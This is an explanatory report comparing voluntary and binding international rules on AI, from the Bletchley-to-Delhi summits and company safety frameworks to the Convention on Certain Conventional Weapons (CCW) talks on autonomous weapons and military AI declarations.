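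Reports differ on how many governments endorsed the Delhi text, partly because more joined afterwards. India's technology minister first announced 88 endorsers (86 countries and two international organisations), according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, gave the same total in March. The final count therefore seems to be 89 countries and two organisations, so headlines about 88 or 91 "countries" are slightly wrong.

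| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in 2024) | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 57 countries, plus international bodies and private organisations | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and two international organisations | Yes | Yes |

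News reports and think tanks gave totals for Paris ranging from 58 to 61, but Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists Estonia twice and includes bodies such as UNESCO.

### Why Washington refused in Paris and signed in Delhi

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. The American delegation reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more attention to national security.

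The British explanation met some scepticism. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A British trade body welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The government's stated complaint was at least coherent, because the Paris statement covers only civil uses of AI and has almost nothing on security. Some safety campaigners disliked the text for a similar reason. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, urged countries not to sign something so vague.

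A year later the Americans signed in Delhi, although they still opposed global rules. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House science adviser said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept cooperation if it is voluntary. Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, interprets the two decisions the same way.

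In the Paris statement, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to two new United Nations bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel, and wanted more "coordination in international governance". The Delhi declaration doesn't mention the UN, and its signatories promise to respect national sovereignty. It also leaves out gender equality, which the Paris statement included. The United States could sign the Delhi declaration without accepting anything it had refused the year before.

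China's endorsement is easier to explain, since it had signed at Bletchley and Paris. The declaration also favours open-source applications and wider access for developing countries, both of which suit a country whose leading developers publish their models' weights. This second explanation is an inference from the text, and China may simply have seen no disadvantage in signing.

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) shows that the decline of safety at the summits began before the change of American president. In late 2023, a year before Donald Trump's re-election, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose models. France had proposed regulating such models only 18 months before. In between, investors had put €105 million into Mistral, a new French developer. One of Mistral's founders, a former minister under President Macron, warned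 that heavy compliance costs could kill the company.

### A scientific report and a network of institutes

Two products of the early summits have continued despite the change of subject. One is a regular review of the science, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. The UN, the EU, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and 29 countries each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had the final word on the contents. China backed the 2026 edition. The United States, which had backed the previous one, declined to. The report is not binding, but it gives governments that disagree about policy a common account of the evidence, and it may have served as a model for the UN's panel, which Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs.

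The other is a network of government institutes that test AI models. The leaders in Seoul called for one, and it began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

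Members of the network of institutes ran three rounds of joint tests between late 2024 and mid-2025, covering models' general abilities, their performance in different languages, and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The main aim was to try out testing methods. Two laboratories can get different results from the same model if their prompts or time limits differ slightly, so governments can't compare findings until they agree on such details. In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance on the subject, written for independent evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's topics, which include choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, and drawing out the full extent of a model's abilities.

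The most consequential tests have come from pairs of members, such as the British and American examination of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Such tests depend on access, which only the developer can give if the model is closed. Four large developers agreed around the time of the Bletchley summit to let governments test models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). By 2026 practice had improved at Anthropic, which let the British and American governments try to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but no international rule requires developers to keep cooperating.

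### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. Four more joined before the Paris summit: the American firms Magic and Nvidia, and the Chinese firms 01.AI and MiniMax.

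The companies all accepted the same text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. Each company promised to assess its frontier models for severe risks and set thresholds, the levels at which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It would explain how it planned to stay below these thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below the threshold. It would publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit.

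No government promised anything as demanding as the pledge to halt. Its weakness is that each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it. For example, a company might set the threshold at "significant" help to someone making a biological weapon, then test a model, conclude that the help is modest and release the model. An outsider who disagreed would have no definition of "significant" to appeal to and might not have seen the test results. The commitments say that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they ask for input from governments on setting the thresholds only "as appropriate" and let companies withhold sensitive commercial information.

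Signatories can also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain why. This flexibility is reasonable in a young field, and outsiders can check whether a company has published its reasons.

### Which companies published a framework

The promise to publish a framework by a set date was the easiest to check, and companies had a mixed record of keeping it. An early-2025 version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the American evaluation group METR, includes frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories, though xAI's was a draft. IBM and Samsung had published material that METR did not count as a framework for severe risks. The other six (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing comparable.

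The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, judged the sixteen original signatories more strictly. It found that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the pledge by the deadline and gave none of them a grade above B-. This is compatible with METR's list of published frameworks, which includes ten of the original sixteen, because The Midas Project also assessed what the frameworks contained. It faulted Meta and xAI, for example, although both had published one.

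Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three from China, missed the deadline and still had no framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One of the three, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), later released GLM-5.2. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed, so Moonshot did not break a Seoul promise when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

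Of the twelve companies that published, Anthropic and OpenAI would almost certainly have done so anyway, because they had released their first frameworks in 2023. Google DeepMind published its own just before the Seoul summit. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all released theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, as the deadline arrived. The timing is good evidence that a non-binding promise with a deadline can change what companies do, at least when the promise is to publish a document.

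The documents are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are expected when a new field is held to such a demanding standard, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so every company could have done better with methods that already existed.

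The wording of the frameworks makes compliance gaps hard to find. Most of them use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one developer releases something dangerous, the others can treat the same danger as normal. OpenAI's April 2025 revision, for instance, allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

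### The White House commitments

In July 2023, before the Seoul pledge, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, pay outsiders who find flaws, label AI-made images and sound, report on what their models can and can't do, study harms to society, and use AI on major problems such as cancer and climate change.

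Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check of these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for an indicator only if they found enough evidence there. Two people separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole group settled the rest.

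| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 50–53% | IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was about 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The average for this commitment is 17% in the paper's summary and 22.9% in its results section. Only the lower figure is possible, because none of the other five companies scored above 67%.) Their highest score was 92%, for labelling AI-made content, but many got full marks only because they made no image or audio models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

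These scores measure what companies disclose, which is different from what they do. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence. A firm might guard its weights well and sensibly say little about how. Some companies had no large model of their own to guard, and Apple had only five months between signing and the cutoff. But the scoring was generous where the promises were vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

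The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, took the top six places with an average of 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. They may have taken their promises more seriously, or they may already have been doing what they promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what counts as fulfilment, fit each company's actual business, and require a public report on what changed after signing. Without such a report, even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the pledge had worked.

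### Weaker pledges in 2026

The promise to halt development has held up less well than the promise to publish. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that expert reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already found some frameworks getting weaker in 2025, without change logs or clear justification. That looks like a breach of the Seoul text, which allowed changes only if the company explained them publicly.

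The retreat is consistent with models of a race, since a company that pledges to pause whatever its rivals do is promising unilateral restraint. Such a pledge required little sacrifice in 2024, when developers thought the most dangerous abilities were still some way off, but it requires more as AI systems approach the threshold.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the newest company scorecard, grades nine companies on six areas of safety practice. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Their scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points (eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026)). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which are from the United States, China and Europe respectively, all failed.

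The grades combine many judgements about governance, openness and technical work, and they do not certify how safe any particular model is. The institute also wants stricter rules, and it compiles the index to put reputational pressure on companies. But the finding about pause commitments depends less on the graders' opinions, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

### The G7's code of conduct

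The Group of Seven, the club of large rich democracies, produced another voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. It came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started in 2023 under Japan's presidency, and it covers tests for biological threats, security, respect for intellectual property and the risk of models that copy themselves, among other things. Kraus quotes Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, as saying that its drafters "built heavily upon" the White House commitments. American promises thus became part of an international text within months, which treaty negotiators could hardly have managed.

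The code at first had no way to show who was following it. At the Paris summit, the OECD added a reporting framework under which companies and other organisations disclose how they apply the code. This is close to the public reporting that Wang and colleagues wanted, and readers can compare answers to common questions, but it still relies on companies to describe themselves accurately. Brookings, which had evaluated the first responses and proposed improvements with the Center for Democracy and Technology, reported in March 2026 that a second version was in progress.

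Political support for the code has weakened since it appeared. In their 2025 statement on AI, G7 leaders focused on prosperity, adoption and energy, and did not use the word "safety". The reporting framework continued despite this because, unlike the summits, it is based in an organisation with permanent staff.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

The UN began working on AI governance late and with a wider membership. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and brought together governments, companies, academics and campaign groups. According to IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN meetings, Secretary-General António Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The UN's scientific panel presented its first findings at the meeting.

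The main idea to emerge was a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a role for the UN in connecting existing initiatives and helping them use compatible rules, without becoming a regulator itself. Smaller coalitions could then move ahead on particular issues, such as detecting deepfakes or preventing AI-made images of sexual abuse, and other countries could adopt what worked. Some countries could also pool computing power to depend less on the United States and China.

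Costa Rica suggested starting with a technical minimum by 2027. Countries would agree on terms, comparable categories of risk, documentation, ways to report incidents, and tests in several languages. If Kenya and Brazil both require a safety assessment but classify risks differently, a small developer has to do the work twice. With shared categories, one assessment might satisfy both. Incident reports in a common format would also let one country learn from an accident in another.

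None of this would restrain the leading developers. Chatham House accepts that the proposal can't bind the United States or China and expects it to be most useful among other countries. Chatham House also compares the approach to the International Civil Aviation Organization and the World Health Organization, but treaties created both of those bodies, whereas the Dialogue was set up by a General Assembly resolution. Months before the Dialogue met, Kratsios dismissed it in Delhi as one of several forums with "a general atmosphere of fear".

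Supporters of the Dialogue value it for other reasons. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, argues that it has a legitimacy the summits lack, since every country can take part. Summaries from Geneva and from a later meeting in New York will also feed into talks among governments, and then into a review of the UN agreement that created the Dialogue. At that review, due between October 2027 and August 2028, states could begin negotiating a legal instrument on AI, or decide that the Dialogue has failed and close it.

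### Speed, breadth and a route into law

The obvious argument for non-binding promises is speed. Sixteen companies accepted the Seoul commitments on a single day in 2024, and most had published a framework nine months later. The Council of Europe's treaty, which opened for signature in 2024, is still not in force. Companies can also join pledges directly. The Chinese company Zhipu accepted the same commitments as OpenAI in Seoul, although China's government stayed away.

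Having many endorsers is a more doubtful advantage. The Delhi declaration has about four times as many endorsers as the Council of Europe treaty has signatories, but it commits them to almost nothing. Seoul had the fewest governments endorsing its main text and produced the most specific promises of any of the summits. The hosts also had different aims, so this doesn't prove that a large group can only agree on vague promises. Still, it is hard to imagine the American government of 2026 endorsing a text containing the Seoul ministers' thresholds.

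The strongest argument for voluntary promises is that they can become law, as the safety frameworks already have. Developers can show that they fulfil the EU AI Act's duties on serious risks by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million if they violate their own. Lawmakers probably could not have written such rules as quickly if companies had not first shown what a framework looks like.

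California's law mostly holds a company to what it chose to write. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, and a framework full of "may consider" is hard to violate. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise less. The EU's criteria limit this incentive because a regulator can object to a framework that is too thin.

Critics reply that voluntary promises can also take the place of law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing, and Axios concluded in July that the voluntary pledge system had begun to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement. The American case fits this worry better than the European one. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect, and three years later the main law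 to build on such promises was a state law.

After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the summits to end. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping them but blame their limited effect on informal rules, an improvised secretariat and agendas that each host sets afresh. What happened to the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds fits this explanation, since the summits had no permanent staff to carry it forward to Paris.

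Velasco and colleagues propose a durable secretariat and two tracks, so that large public meetings do not crowd out sustained work on frontier AI. Switzerland could try this when it hosts the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and Oweke sees early signs of a return to safety and security. Deciding whom to admit to the smaller track is harder. The institutes' network already works well together, but it does not include China, which makes the best open-weight models.

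## Two routes to rules on military AI

The AI summits mostly avoided weapons. The Paris statement covers only civil uses of AI, and the Council of Europe's treaty leaves out national defence. Governments have discussed military AI in other forums. Since 2023 they have pursued both a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and non-binding agreements on military AI. These efforts allow the closest available comparison of binding and non-binding rules, although the treaty talks cover a narrower subject.

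The UN describes an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. A drone that a pilot steers by video does not fit this description, but it may if its software can find and attack a vehicle after the pilot loses the signal.

### A convention in which every member has a veto

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the CCW as a framework with five protocols, each covering one category of weapon. The CCW has 128 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Each member chooses which protocols to accept, so a new one on autonomous weapons would bind only the states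 that accepted it.

The members take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. This has sometimes worked, as in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people before such weapons had spread. All three of those powers later accepted the ban. A state can stay out of a protocol by declining to join, but blocking the protocol also prevents other states from creating a standard that they could use to criticise that state.

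Experts met informally to discuss autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016, and the members then set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's instructions became more ambitious. In 2021 the members told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), without settling whether the instrument would be binding.

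The group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of later remarks by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* described it as defining these weapons and as a first step towards treaty talks. The draft under discussion in March had proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure that the weapons comply with the laws of war (Al-Monitor, 2026).

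During the 2026 talks, Belgium's delegation warned against a "consensus spree" in which states kept deleting paragraphs to reach agreement, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. States also argued over whether to keep the word "lethal", which might exclude systems built to destroy equipment or to injure people. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will, warned that an instrument might cover some autonomous weapons and leave the rest unregulated. At the talks, the United States responded that states needed both quality and consensus, and was confident that they could have both.

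### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The members had to decide what to do with this text at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. His proposal still used the words "draft protocol", according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

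Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. The day before, Løvold (2026) had reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. Once the substantive talks began, a clear majority backed negotiating a protocol by 2028. The wording then changed several times in closed meetings.

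| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Later on Friday and overnight | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
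| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate"; "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

This sequence comes from Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and his account of the closed-door talks is partly second-hand. He writes that Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and that its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. News agencies agree with him on the result. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and attributes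 the weakened outcome to Russia.

It is hard to tell how much the American position mattered on the last night. The United States wanted voluntary norms instead of a treaty, but Russia's objection was enough to block the mandate, so the United States did not have to object too. If Russia had given way, the United States might have blocked the mandate or let it through.

### What the decision commits states to

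The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), it will draft provisions and then recommend whether they should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Members would have to approve that recommendation at a later meeting, again by consensus, so an opponent can block a treaty either during drafting or at that meeting. In the meantime, the process does not require any state to stop developing or using autonomous weapons.

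The deadline for the work is 2028, but António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had called for states to go much further and agree a binding instrument by 2026. Some reports describe 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, but states have now missed it either way.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The successive mandates give some support to both views. The members still use the verb "elaborate", as they did in 2021. But what they are elaborating has changed from possible measures, to elements of an instrument, to an instrument, and a group with a complete draft would be in a better position if the Russian or American government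 changed its mind. A diplomat who attended told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility", which seems accurate.

### How many states want a treaty

Campaigners often cite votes in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on this subject are not binding. On 29 October 2026, 163 states supported the latest one in committee, a figure also given in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support in committee was similar in the three previous years, at 164 states in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. The majority is large but has not grown since 2023. It has also lost its most powerful member, the United States, which voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025.

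A government could vote for the 2025 resolution and still prefer a non-binding result to a treaty. The operative part, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, asked the CCW's members to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation".

Other counts come closer to measuring support for a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states said jointly that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. By August 2026 the number was over 70, including 66 members of the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The campaign counted 98 during the November conference. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, suggests that all of them want a binding text, but JURIST describes them as supporting one or being open to negotiating one. Support has grown since the statement by 42 states,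 though the looser definition may explain some of the increase.

### Leaving the convention, as with landmines

If the CCW cannot produce a treaty, willing states can negotiate one elsewhere. States have done this twice, both times after CCW talks achieved less than they wanted.

In 1996 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They signed it in December 1997, and it entered into force in 1999. In 2006 the CCW's members could not agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway started separate talks, and states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008 that entered into force in 2010. Both negotiations allowed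 decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no single state could weaken the text by refusing to agree.

The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but more than 160 states joined the landmine ban and destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended. Even the United States stopped exporting them, though it had started to do so before the treaty. In November 2024, however, it agreed to supply some to Ukraine.

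Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty banning them. Al-Monitor links the withdrawals to Russian threats. They illustrate the participation gap, because members bordering a powerful outsider came to think their own restraint was too dangerous. But this took more than 25 years to happen, and most members have stayed.

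A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to keep than the ban on mines. Inspectors can count mines and watch a state destroy them, but a state might make a remotely piloted drone autonomous with new software. Mines were also an old weapon that many armies thought they could do without. Autonomy is becoming more useful, partly because a drone that chooses its own targets doesn't need a link to a pilot, which jamming can cut.

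A treaty without the major powers could still protect some people. Each member that gave up attacks without human control would spare civilians in its own wars, whatever outsiders did. Protecting civilians therefore resembles Barrett's ten-state example, in that it does not require every state to take part. Such a treaty would do much less to slow an arms race among the states that stayed out. Løvold thinks that states serious about protecting people will now have to go outside the CCW. But they would lose the one forum where Russia and the United States are working on a text with them, just after both countries agreed to continue that work for two more years.

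The UN General Assembly is another possible venue, since it can open negotiations by majority vote. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### The American declaration

The United States chose a non-binding route in February 2023, when it presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It revised the text with other governments and opened it to endorsement that November.

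The declaration lists ten measures. Endorsing states agree, among other things, to review whether AI systems comply with international law, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to train the people who operate the systems. They should give each system a well-defined use, test it for that use, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not ban any weapons. The February 2023 version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out.

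Thirty-one states endorsed the declaration at first, and 58 had done so by late 2024. Neither Russia nor China was among them. The endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups on how to put the measures into practice. Austria, which has led the treaty campaign at the UN, took charge of one of the groups, so it evidently did not think voluntary rules would get in the way of a treaty.

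Endorsing the declaration required little change from the United States. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required commanders to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it provided for testing and senior review. The declaration was mostly an invitation to other governments to adopt practices already in written American policy. That could be valuable in a country whose army had no policy on AI, but American support is weak evidence that the declaration changed anything.

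### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). They invited companies, researchers and campaign groups as well as governments. Each summit produced a non-binding text.

| Text | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
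| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of them.

In the Hague text, governments recognised that military AI carries risks and that people must remain responsible for its use, but they mostly promised to keep discussing it. The Seoul blueprint was longer and more specific. Its endorsers accepted that humans should stay in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, a point the American declaration had dropped, and that states should prevent AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the blueprint.

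In A Coruña, governments considered about twenty principles, including clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing, and sharing information on national oversight where national security allowed. Support was more than 40% lower than in Seoul. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who advised on the process, thought some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Tension between the United States and its European allies also made some hesitate.

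The usual argument that more states will join if a text is non-binding held only while the texts were general. When the REAIM hosts asked for somewhat more, most of the governments attending declined to endorse the text, including the most powerful, the United States.

Nine months after declining the A Coruña text, the United States told the CCW conference that it preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. The two positions are compatible if Washington wants only norms that it wrote or that are less demanding than those in A Coruña. But turning down a voluntary text gives other governments less reason to accept voluntary texts as a substitute for law. China has also been inconsistent, since it endorsed the weakest text but neither of the later ones. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi did agree on a narrower point when they affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use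 nuclear weapons.

### Why major powers oppose a treaty

Russia argues that existing law is enough because the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. Those laws do apply, whichever weapon an army uses. The army must direct its attacks at military targets, take precautions, and avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Russia also wants any discussion to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

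Most of the governments at the conference replied that nobody designed these laws for automated decisions about targets. The clearest example is the rule on excessive harm, which requires a commander to weigh expected civilian deaths against the advantage of a particular attack. That is possible for a known building at a known time. But if the commander releases a weapon that searches a large area for hours and chooses its own targets, there may be no particular attack to judge. Existing law does not clearly state how large the area may be, how long the search may last, or how much the commander must know. A protocol could set such limits, though the phrase "context appropriate" in the March draft would have left most of them open.

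The lack of an agreed definition of autonomous weapons was for years a serious objection to regulating them, because air defence systems have long been able to shoot down missiles automatically and few governments want to ban those systems. China made the problem harder in 2022 by defining "unacceptable" autonomous weapons so narrowly that almost no army would want one. Its criteria included that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. The objection is weaker since Russia and the United States both accepted the consensus text of September 2026. Difficult cases remain, such as a soldier who has two seconds to approve a target that the software has chosen.

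**Rivals would cheat.** Thierer's worry that honest states would fall behind also applies to weapons. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments face a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but don't want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. This is the most serious of the three reasons because software is hard to inspect.

A treaty on military AI would be hard to verify in advance, but so are other laws of war that states already accept, including the ban on attacking civilians. Investigators establish breaches afterwards, from wreckage, recordings and witnesses. A treaty could also require armies to keep logs showing who approved each attack. The logs would help only if states had to disclose them, and a state that had cheated could falsify them. Checking afterwards may be good enough for rules on how an army uses a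 weapon, but it would not reassure a state that fears a surprise attack by thousands of autonomous drones.

Another, simpler explanation is that Russia, the United States and other leading developers of AI weapons want fewer restrictions on developing them, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. That motive is consistent with all three arguments and does not make any of them wrong.

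### Participation, scope and conduct

The binding route has attracted more states. Russia, the United States and China all belong to the CCW, and the 98 states open to a binding instrument outnumber the endorsers of any voluntary text. But these 98 have not accepted any obligations, while the 58 endorsers of the American declaration have at least accepted ten measures. The landmine ban may be a fairer comparison. Far more states joined it than have endorsed any voluntary text on military AI, although it required them to give up a weapon.

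The voluntary texts have the wider scope. The CCW talks concern weapons that engage targets without human intervention, so they leave out software that recommends targets for a person to approve. The declaration and the REAIM texts cover such software too, and it may matter more at present than fully autonomous weapons. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds checking each person that a program called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even if the magazine was right, a treaty on fully autonomous weapons might not apply, because an officer approved each attack.

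Neither route has yet produced precise rules. The declaration's "appropriate" care and training and the phrase "context appropriate" control are both open to very broad interpretation. The treaty route at least has precise precedents, since the protocol on blinding lasers and the two bans negotiated outside the CCW each forbid a defined weapon outright.

There is little evidence that either route has changed how armies behave. No army is known to have given up or redesigned a weapon because of the declaration, a REAIM text or the CCW talks. The declaration does not require endorsers to report publicly on what they have done, so outsiders cannot tell whether endorsing it has changed how an army tests its systems.

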